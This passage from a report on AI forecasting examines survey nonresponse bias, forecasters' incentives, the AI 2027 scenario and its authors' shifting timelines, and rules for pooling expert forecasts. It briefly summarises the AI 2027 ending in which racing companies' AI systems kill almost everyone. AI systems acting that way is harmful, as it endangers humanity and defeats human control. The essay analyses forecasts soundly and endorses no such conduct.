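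Reweighting also does not remove bias from traits that nobody measured, because it assumes that respondents resemble nonrespondents in the same category. Suppose that affiliated people still say 40%, while half of the unaffiliated people on the list would say 30% and half would say 10%. If those who would say 30% are twice as likely to respond, the average among unaffiliated respondents is 23.3%, but the true unaffiliated average is 20%. Reweighting by affiliation would not correct that error.

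| Quantity (invented figures) | Mean forecast |
|---|---|
| Everyone on the list | 22.8% |
| Respondents, unweighted | 28.0% |
| Respondents, weighted by affiliation | 25.7% |

Weighting removes less than half of the error in this case. The organiser can't detect the rest because enthusiasm about AI is not one of the eight traits.

LEAP's weights also weren't used in the statistical tests that found so few differences between the professions. If the economists who joined are more interested in AI than those who declined, the panel could make the two professions look more alike than they are.

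Even a panel that matched its list perfectly would depend on decisions about who belongs on the list. LEAP gives each profession a quarter of the total weight. Industry supplied 32% of the names on its first list and policy 21%, but these shares reflect how many names the institute set out to collect and could find. Without a census of AI experts, we can't tell whether a quarter is too much or too little. AI Impacts' narrower list of recent authors at AI venues leaves out most economists and policy researchers. That list is better for learning what AI scientists believe, while LEAP's is more useful to a minister choosing advisers on AI and employment.

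Reweighting a panel to match a list also doesn't necessarily make its forecast more accurate. If the outcome in the first example were 30%, the unweighted mean of 25.6% would be closer than the corrected 22.8%. In the 2022 tournament, many of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, and the AI experts came closer than the superforecasters on the four AI milestones. This is a reason not to assume that giving affiliated members less weight makes a panel more accurate, though it doesn't show that affiliation improves forecasts.

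### Response rates in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys had response rates of 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in the latest round. These are higher than LEAP's 7%, but LEAP asks participants to complete monthly surveys for a year. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with around 10% expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. Their rate was therefore normal for a survey of that size. The response rate doesn't determine how biased the results are, however, because bias also depends on whether people's views affect their decision to answer.

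For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing, which left 2,778 respondents. About 97% of the people who did not respond had never opened the survey, so its questions about extinction can't have put them off. They might have recognised the organisation's name, but the invitations described the subject only vaguely.

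AI Impacts also tested payment, offering $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment should attract some people who have no strong feelings about the future of AI, although a higher response rate doesn't by itself show that it did.

In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. The later questions in the 2022 survey were therefore more exposed to bias from people dropping out.

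Sarma and colleagues are concerned about too many optimists. Another concern is that people with an ideological interest in AI's future may be more willing to answer. Grace and colleagues reply that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, and 10.3% about its social effects. They also report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates and that their checks found no bias likely to affect the results greatly.

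The reply is fairly convincing about a committed minority. On average, respondents gave a 9% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If the 10.3% who had thought most about social effects gave 20% on average (an invented figure), removing all of them would lower the overall average only to about 7.7%. But the reply is weaker if many respondents had a mild interest in AI risk, because someone can care about it without having thought about it extensively. The same percentages for people who did not respond would help to settle this, but the survey could not collect them.

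According to Murphy and colleagues, respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and both traits were associated with earlier HLMI forecasts. The survey's overall forecast may therefore have been somewhat earlier than if everyone invited had responded.

### Careers, money and conviction

Weighting can correct the share of laboratory staff in a panel, but not any bias in their forecasts. Many of these staff stand to gain if investors expect rapid progress, and people who have devoted their careers to a technology may find it easier to believe in. Both influences would make their forecasts too early. But laboratory staff may also play down dangers that could lead to regulation, or know about unpublished progress.

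Industry staff have a quarter of the weight in LEAP's expert view, so Murphy and colleagues go too far when they describe it as "free from the potential distorting effects of financial incentives" that may influence industry leaders' public statements. The industry members' forecasts are close to those of the other professions, which is evidence against a large commercial bias. But only 20 of the 76 industry members work for the five companies LEAP lists as leading, and those 20 may not be typical of their colleagues. Several panel members also skip questions they have inside information about, so the panel can lose the answers of people who know the most.

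Optimistic claims by AI companies can also influence forecasters who neither work for them nor own their shares. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Panelists who gave high forecasts on those problems frequently cited his statement as evidence, while one sceptic dismissed predictions from "corporate spokespeople with vested interests".

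Safety researchers have an interest in AI being seen as powerful and dangerous, because grants and jobs in their field depend on other people believing it is. This could raise their estimates of risk, but people who already expected dangerous AI also had more reason to enter the field, so a link between the job and the belief doesn't show that the job caused the belief. LEAP's affiliation variable can't separate these explanations, because it combines funding, conviction and subject of research.

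Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, helped to pay for both LEAP and the AI Impacts surveys. Funders could influence which questions organisers ask even if they don't affect the answers. There is no evidence here that the money changed any result. AI Impacts also registered its 2023 analysis in advance and released anonymised data for others to check.

Academic sceptics have interests too. A professor who has publicly predicted that language models will soon reach their limits has a reputation to protect, and one who develops a rival approach benefits if funders lose faith in the dominant one. Some LEAP panelists who doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem argued that doing so would require entirely new architectures. A researcher working on such architectures has a professional reason to say so, but may also understand the weaknesses of current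 systems better than most.

These accounts of motive are mostly conjecture, and they are easy to construct for any group whose forecast one dislikes. LEAP could provide better evidence because it follows the same people for years. If members forecast earlier dates after joining a laboratory and later dates after leaving, while colleagues who did not change jobs showed no such shift, that would suggest the job influences the forecast. The institute would still have to work out whether the cause was money or what people learn inside a laboratory.

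## Small groups close to the technology: AI 2027 and the laboratories

A broad panel's combined forecast can give too little weight to its best-informed members. Suppose that ten of LEAP's 339 experts have seen an unreleased model score 60% on a test, while the others expect a score of 30%. If those ten answer 60%, the panel's mean rises by less than one percentage point and its median stays at 30%. Anyone who could identify the ten in advance would get a more accurate forecast by using only their answers.

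The best-known forecast by a small group of close observers is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives within about a year. In the ending the group considered more likely, companies keep racing and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the leading company slows down for a few months and makes its systems safe.

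### The people behind AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led AI 2027, worked on OpenAI's policy team until 2024. Eli Lifland is a superforecaster who ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen was the third full-time author. Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The group already included a former laboratory employee and a generalist forecaster, but all three full-time authors followed AI for a living.

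Part of Kokotajlo's reputation rests on a 2021 blog post about how AI would develop up to 2026. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". He helped write AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so this isn't a neutral assessment. Many other people published forecasts in 2021, and readers mostly remember the ones that turned out well.

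### How the dates were built

Kokotajlo first reached his date by judgement. In 2024 he thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He also thought that, on trends at the time, AI systems would reach the top score on every benchmark he knew of by the end of 2027.

The team later built a numerical model, which Lifland explains in *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. The model starts from METR's time horizons and combines an estimate of how fast they will grow with an estimate of how long they must be before AI can do all of a company's coding. A separate forecast covers the time from full coding automation to AGI. Lifland thinks this period could be short, because AI that speeds up research helps to build better AI, which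 speeds up research further. But improvements also become harder to find, and he is very unsure how the two effects balance.

The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. In his original model, Lifland assigned a 45% chance to equal doubling times, 45% to shrinking ones and 10% to lengthening ones. In his current model, he assigns about 90% to shrinking ones. He argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. The time horizon would then be infinite, which it could never become if doubling times stayed equal.

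If the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, infinitely many doublings take

D + kD + k²D + … = D/(1 − k)

With D at 4 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months if k is 0.9, after 80 months if k is 0.95 and after 400 months if k is 0.99. (The actual model replaces months with effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms and data.) Lifland told Filan that the shape of this curve is very hard to estimate. He relied partly on intuition about how much easier it is to progress from hundred-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones. Nobody gets much experience of hundred-year tasks by following AI closely, so the forecasters' inside knowledge gives them little help in estimating one of the numbers that most affect their forecast date.

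### How the authors' medians moved

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) traces the two men's forecasts of AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about 1.5 years reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

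| When stated | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (early for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

This history supports listening to people like Kokotajlo. His median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since 2021, while Lifland's fell by decades, as did the dates in the AI Impacts surveys. Lifland cut ten years from his median timeline in 2022 after he, like Hypermind's forecasters, badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. But AGI has not arrived, so the others may have moved towards a date that is too early.

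The two medians were 11 years apart in January 2024 and three years apart when AI 2027 appeared, mostly because Lifland changed his. He cites better benchmark scores than he expected and early versions of the team's model, but he attributes his shift in mid-2024 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Social influence therefore explains some of the agreement between the two forecasters. AI Futures Project describes part of the remaining gap as a "pure vibes-level difference" in how soon progress in coding agents will lead to full automation.

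After publication, both men at first moved their forecasts later. In July 2025 Lifland added two years to his, because the team had corrected errors in its model and because METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers. Two outside critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, had pointed out several of the model's problems. Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms but disagreed that such modelling has little value.

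In April 2026 the authors moved their forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon needed to automate coding, at 80% success, from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend starting from a time horizon of 1.5 hours, the old assumptions put coding automation about 66 months away and the new ones about 42. Close observers can make such revisions within weeks of a new model's release, but one impressive model can sway a small group more than it should.

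### The authors' own grades

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They estimated that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
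| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how one averages. Of the 15 individual predictions, seven concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category so that these seven would not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

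The grade for time horizons is just as sensitive, because it depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the team's model, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the team's original graph, which contained an error. The team also gave a low grade to its forecast of how much AI speeds up research, largely because its members now think they overestimated the speed-up that already existed in early 2025.

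In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to between 70% and 90% and used 75% to calculate new dates. They had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the change doesn't show that progress sped up by the same amount. Their largest quantitative error was in predicting how many Americans would name AI as a major problem. They also marked down the scenario's account of mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects. AI Futures Project has not listed a newer grade.

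The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. If events moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. At 75%, it would begin after 28 months, in August 2027. This calculation assumes that the scenario is right apart from its speed. The 2025 predictions can't test that assumption, because the most disputed claim, that automated research will cause a very rapid takeoff, concerns later years.

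A grade below 100% also doesn't mean the authors' central forecasts were too early. One of them wrote, in a reply to the LessWrong post *My AI predictions for 2027*, that the scenario was roughly their 80th percentile for aggressiveness, so they thought slower progress much more likely than faster progress. At a constant 75% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive in late 2028, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028. However, the authors expect progress to slow as companies run out of room to expand their computing power and staff.

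Few outsiders have graded these forecasts. In autumn 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged progress to be somewhat behind the scenario, but the post thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outside assessment of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. These ratings can't be turned into a Brier score because the essay's predictions had no probabilities attached.

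### Dated forecasts from the laboratories

Heads of AI companies often say that AGI is a few years away, but few define it well enough for anyone to score the claim. In a review of forecasts, 80,000 Hours reported that in January 2025 they were predicting AGI in two to five years. It also noted that they had been among the most accurate about recent progress, but still too optimistic.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research proposed a test under which this prediction fails if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't automate AI research, the remote work in most scientific fields, or the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

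Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance. Anthropic stated no probability, so Redwood Research assumed that it meant about 50%. On that assumption, if the prediction failed, that would be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement, because it would favour Redwood Research's forecast by 94 to 50, or almost two to one. A success would favour Anthropic's forecast by more than eight to one.

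Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research concluded that this hadn't happened, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. The share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how useful it is. Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster, when it was probably writing most of the code they kept.

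One missed deadline and one open prediction, both from the same company, can't show how laboratory leaders forecast in general. They do fit the pattern in AI 2027, which mostly predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

### Would averaging have helped?

LEAP's experts, by contrast, underestimated AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath. If insiders overestimate progress and broad panels underestimate it, the true value lies between their forecasts, and averaging them should help. Testing this requires both groups to forecast the same quantity, but AI 2027 made no predictions for either benchmark.

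Among questions that have resolved, the AI Digest survey offers the closest comparison with AI 2027, although its respondents were not a wide panel and Lifland helped to run it. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey's forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 and AI 2027's forecast of 85% for the middle of that year were both too high. Both revenue forecasts were too low. The survey's median for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion, less than the $18 billion that AI 2027 forecast for the leading company alone. The survey therefore implied less than $16 billion for OpenAI, and averaging that with AI 2027's figure would have given less than $17 billion, further from the actual $20 billion than AI 2027's own forecast.

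LEAP's median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, while a central trajectory from the AI 2027 model gives about three working weeks, or 120 hours. The recent trend points to about 11 hours.

Time horizons grow by doubling, so it makes sense to average their logarithms. For LEAP's 3.4 hours and the scenario's 120, this gives about 20 hours, which is 1.8 times the projected 11 hours. LEAP's figure would be too low by a factor of 3.2 and the scenario's too high by a factor of 11. An ordinary average would give 62 hours and be less accurate than LEAP's figure alone. Even the logarithmic average is more accurate than LEAP's figure only if the final figure is above about 8 hours.

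This is a single comparison, its outcome is still unknown, and LEAP's experts answered a year later with much more information. The 120 hours comes from a trajectory in which AI automates coding by March 2027, which AI 2027 did not treat as its median. Insiders and wide panels have forecast too few of the same quantities for anyone to tell whether averaging their forecasts improves accuracy.

### Eight specialists and ten superforecasters

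In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on the acceleration of AI research by AI, the part of AI 2027 that nobody can test yet. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

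| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition cut the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about whether AI will become that good at research. If acceleration required such AI, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 44% chance of developing it (8/18) and the specialists' about 98% (20/20.5). Both percentages are rough, because dividing medians is inexact and acceleration could have other causes.

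Beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have told both groups little, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

The specialists and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The specialists' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The specialists generally thought such an acceleration meant that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided about whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such changes.

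One of the eight specialists had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant subject and three others had done machine-learning research. All eight had experience forecasting AI trends, so they resembled the AI 2027 team more than they resembled AI researchers in general. With groups this small, recruiting two or three different people could have changed the medians substantially.

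### Whether to defer to insiders

The best reason to defer to insiders is that they may know facts that others can't see. AI Futures Project's newest method depends heavily on one such fact, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the point when companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19/1), or 4.2 doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

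The same calculation gives September 2027 if today's uplift is 4, and May 2029 if it is 1.2. People inside the companies may not know which figure is closest, despite their access to the technology. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues think the staff probably overestimate their uplift.

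Insiders also share assumptions. Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date for coding automation, and this made him slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his own inputs, and the forecasters admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Three methods with highly correlated errors provide little more evidence than one.

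The wider community is small, too. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the uplift doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had co-written their July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of AI Futures Project's model. If these people later report similar dates, an organiser who counts them as separate sources will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

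Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves give only a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated AI research soon. They reason that if nobody at the companies thought it possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least slight evidence for it. But the presence of such believers is much weaker evidence than their absence would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 99% chance that some researchers would predict automation by 2029 if it were coming, and a 90% chance if it weren't. Hearing such a prediction would favour automation by a factor of only 1.1, while hearing none would count against it by a factor of 10.

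If insiders' advantage lies in knowing facts such as the uplift at their companies, a wide panel can use those facts once someone publishes them, without adopting the insiders' assumptions about hundred-year tasks or rapid takeoff. Facts that companies keep secret are harder to use, because the panel has to decide how far to trust a forecast whose evidence it can't check.

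## Medians, weights and recalibration in a mixed panel

How much new members change a panel's forecast depends on the rule for combining answers. The same two new members can lower a forecast by about a third under one rule and by four-fifths under another.

### Three ways to average five people

Suppose three AI researchers put the probability of some event at 10%, 20% and 40%. The organiser then adds an economist who says 5% and a historian who says 1%. The mean of the five answers is 15.2%, and the median is 10%.

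A third rule averages the members' log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of their odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The five members' log-odds are −4.60, −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and −0.41. Their mean is −2.31, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9.1%.

| Panel (invented) | Mean | Median | Mean of log-odds |
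|---|---|---|---|
| Three researchers | 23.3% | 20% | 20.9% |
| With the economist (5%) and the historian (1%) | 15.2% | 10% | 9.1% |
| The same, but the historian says 0.01% | 15.0% | 10% | 3.8% |
| The same, but the historian says 90% | 33.0% | 20% | 27.9% |

When the historian's answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, the mean barely changes and the median doesn't change, but the log-odds forecast drops by more than half. If the historian said exactly zero, the log-odds forecast would be zero whatever the others said.

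The rule for combining forecasts matters a great deal for AI catastrophes, where people's estimates differ by large factors. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2030 was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts. The mean of the two is 0.01%, about seven times the 0.0014% from averaging their log-odds. Averaging log-odds is better if the very low figure reflects real knowledge, and worse if the forecasters behind it were careless about the difference between one in ten thousand and one in a million.

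Forecasts of dates raise a similar problem. Suppose one expert is 80% sure that HLMI will arrive between 2030 and 2034, and another is 80% sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2054. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2040 to 2044, a period that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities year by year instead puts about 40% on each of the original ranges. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a test of endpoint averaging on 33 studies in which experts gave ranges for quantities that analysts could check. In 18 of them, the averaged ranges fitted the true values so badly that a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 5% of the time.

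### Medians and means on real questions

The *AIA Forecaster* report scores both the mean and the median on ForecastBench, a set of yes/no questions for comparing AI systems with people. The last row of the table comes from repeated runs of the report's own AI system.

| Who forecast | Answers per question | Brier score of the mean | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | About 8 | 0.1123 | 0.1110 |
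| Public | About 49 | 0.1586 | 0.1450 |
| One AI system, run repeatedly | 10 | 0.1140 | 0.1138 |

Switching from the mean to the median improved the score of the public, probably the most uneven crowd, by 9%. It improved the superforecasters' score by 1% and the AI system's by almost nothing.

A likely reason is that careless answers to questions about unlikely events are nearly all too high, and low answers can do little to offset them because no one can answer below 0%. If 40 people correctly give an event a 3% chance and nine others answer 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 11.6% and the median is 3%.

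But the median would also be 3% if the nine were specialists with excellent reasons for saying 50%. A median protects a panel from a minority of bad newcomers, but it also loses most of what a minority of good ones could add. One compromise is to take the median within each profession and average those medians, which here gives 26.5%. This protects each group from its careless members, but it gives the nine as much influence as the other 40 combined.

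The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of aggregation rule. Using the median instead of the mean lowered the public's Brier score by 0.014, while the gap between the public's mean and the superforecasters' mean was 0.046.

### Weights based on past accuracy

An organiser can keep a broad panel and still limit the influence of poor forecasters by giving more weight to members with good records. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for engineering risks, analysts ask experts about the quantities of interest and also set them test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will.

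Each expert states ranges, which the analysts score in two ways. The first score, statistical accuracy, is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least as badly. That probability is 26% if two of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, and about 1 in 110,000 if seven do. The second score, information, is higher when the ranges are narrower. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and exclude experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off.

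Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. When panels are that uneven, giving better experts more weight can improve the forecast. Weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in 32 of the studies when Colson and Cooke scored them on the same questions they had used to set the weights. In a fairer test, they set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the forecasts on the rest. Weighted forecasts did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if weighting made no difference.

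The weighted forecasts' advantage came from narrower ranges. In the fairer test, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. An organiser who mainly wants well-calibrated ranges might therefore prefer equal weights. Cooke also helped evaluate his own method, and some earlier checks by other researchers found no significant advantage. These tests don't cover the questions the studies were meant to answer, because analysts rarely learn the true values.

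Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight people by how much they improve the group's forecast. A member's contribution is

average over past questions of (group's score with the member − group's score without the member)

where a higher score is better. If the event in the five-person example happens, the mean forecast of 15.2% has a Brier score of 0.72. Without the researcher who said 40%, the mean would be 9% and the Brier score 0.83, so that researcher helped. Without the historian who said 1%, the mean would be 18.75% and the Brier score 0.66, so the historian did harm. Members whose average contribution is positive get weights in proportion to it, and the others get none.

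Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on 104 current events with 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of them. The weights closed 28% of the gap between the simple mean's score and a perfect one. Weighting the same volunteers by their own past scores did worse than the simple mean. Budescu and Chen explain that people's forecasts are highly correlated, so nearly everyone scores well on some questions and badly on others. A person's own score is therefore a poor guide to whether they know something the crowd doesn't. Contribution weights also beat the simple mean on 71 of 90 later events.

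A study of 76 professional forecasters of European inflation suggests that a weak forecaster can still improve a panel's forecast. Fifteen of the 76 scored worse on average than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, yet they improved the group's forecast on average. Choosing forecasters only by their own accuracy would have excluded all 15.

In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) propose a simpler use of track records, averaging the forecasts of three to six well-chosen experts and leaving out everyone else. Soll says in Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that the method is meant for organisers with perhaps 30 to 100 people to choose from. In the inflation data, an equal average of the top six contributors did best, improving on the simple mean by 11%, compared with 7% for weighting all of the roughly 36 positive contributors.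 Averages of fewer than three people did worse than the simple mean.

If an organiser selects only six forecasters, they can easily all come from one profession. Recruiting from several professions can still help, because it gives the organiser more kinds of forecaster to select from.

### Too few test questions about AI

All these methods depend on people who did well on past questions also doing well on the one that matters. That assumption failed even between two closely related subjects. Budescu and Chen found that 41% of the professional forecasters helped the group on either inflation or GDP growth but not both. On GDP growth, neither the simple mean nor the weighted forecast beat assigning equal probabilities to the outcomes, so there was little knowledge for the weighting to use. If skill doesn't carry over from inflation to growth in the same economy over the same nine months, it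 may not carry over from benchmark scores to the date of HLMI.

Weighting also requires a fair number of past questions. A simulation in Chen's *Contribution weighted model*, a set of slides on the method, used 40 practice questions to choose 15 contributors. Three years after the 2022 tournament, only 38 of its questions had resolved, and not all of them concerned AI.

Questions about AI often have correlated outcomes, which makes a small number of them even less informative. Suppose three benchmark results all fall outside a forecaster's 90% ranges. If the benchmarks were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss all three only once in 1,000 times, and the classical model would give this forecaster almost no weight. If all three results depended on the same jump in the quality of language models, the chance would be close to one in ten, and the forecaster would lose nearly all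 influence over the panel because of a single mistake.

Weighting participants by short-run accuracy would hardly have changed the 2022 tournament's average estimate of AI risk, since their accuracy and their estimates were almost uncorrelated. Track records are more useful for forecasting next year's benchmark scores, because the questions used to measure accuracy closely resemble the question being forecast.

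### Pushing the average away from 50%

An average can be too cautious when members know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then finds independent evidence that is four times as likely if an event is coming as if it isn't. Each now forecasts 80%, so their average is also 80%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%. Extremizing moves the pooled forecast towards that person's forecast. If both forecasters had found the same evidence, 80% would already be right.

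The usual formula multiplies the average log-odds by a number d:

log-odds of the pooled forecast = d × (average of the members' log-odds)

When d is 1, this is the log-odds rule from the five-person example. When d is 2, it squares the odds, which turns 80% into 94%. The *AIA Forecaster* report uses √3, or about 1.73, which turns 80% into 92%. Extremizing ten runs of its AI system this way improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1085. According to the report, language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, so correcting that bias, rather than combining separate information, may have produced much of the gain.

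Superforecasters' pooled forecasts did best with a d of 1.72, almost the same number, but the researchers could find that value only because they already knew the outcomes. When they estimated a similar correction for the AI system from a different set of questions, it produced little more than half of the improvement.

Extremizing moves a forecast further from 50%, which makes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% worse. Weighting AI experts and superforecasters equally gave AI a 5.5% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal that it won in 2025. Extremizing this forecast by squaring the odds lowers it to 0.3% and worsens the log score from 2.9 to 5.7. Extremizing would have treated the two groups' shared error as two separate pieces of evidence.

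Extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction even when everyone reasons well, because the formula uses 50% as the starting point. Suppose a type of event happens 10% of the time, and two forecasters each find separate evidence that favours one occurring by four to one. Each raises their probability from 10% to 31%, and someone with both pieces of evidence would say 64%. Extremizing by squaring the odds would instead lower the forecast from 31% to 16%. Forecasters who start from a long record of failed promises about AI and then see surprising progress could be in this position.

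Extremizing is therefore most likely to help when members have separate information, state their views cautiously and start near even odds. Broadening a panel strengthens the case for extremizing only if the newcomers bring new information. The professions on LEAP seem to rely on many of the same sources, which is a reason not to extremize their average.

### Discussion and independent answers

Panel members can also share their information with each other. In the Delphi method, experts answer privately, a facilitator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their forecasts, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for an economist to disagree with a famous computer scientist.

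Research on social influence gives mixed results. Budescu and Chen cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which even mild influence reduced a crowd's accuracy on simple estimates. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, cite other studies in which structured discussion improved experts' forecasts, and two in which it improved calibration even though the experts already had the same background material. Discussion may help because it lets people check the reasons behind an estimate instead of just copying the number.

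Discussion can also make a panel look more certain even if its members have learned nothing. If all five members of the hypothetical panel moved halfway towards their mean of 15.2%, the range of their answers would shrink from 39 percentage points to 19.5, but the mean would not change.

The *AIA Forecaster* report tested several ways of resolving disagreement among ten runs of its system. Asking a language model to read and combine the ten forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.1168, worse than the simple mean's 0.1140, partly because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The score improved to 0.1125 when the model identified the points in dispute, searched for the facts and changed the mean only if it was highly confident. The differences are small and the forecasters were not people, but a Delphi facilitator could easily copy the procedure.

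Discussion also weakens the case for extremizing, because members who have shared their evidence no longer hold separate pieces of it. An organiser who records private forecasts before and after the discussion can compare the two sets once the outcome is known.

### AI systems as panel members

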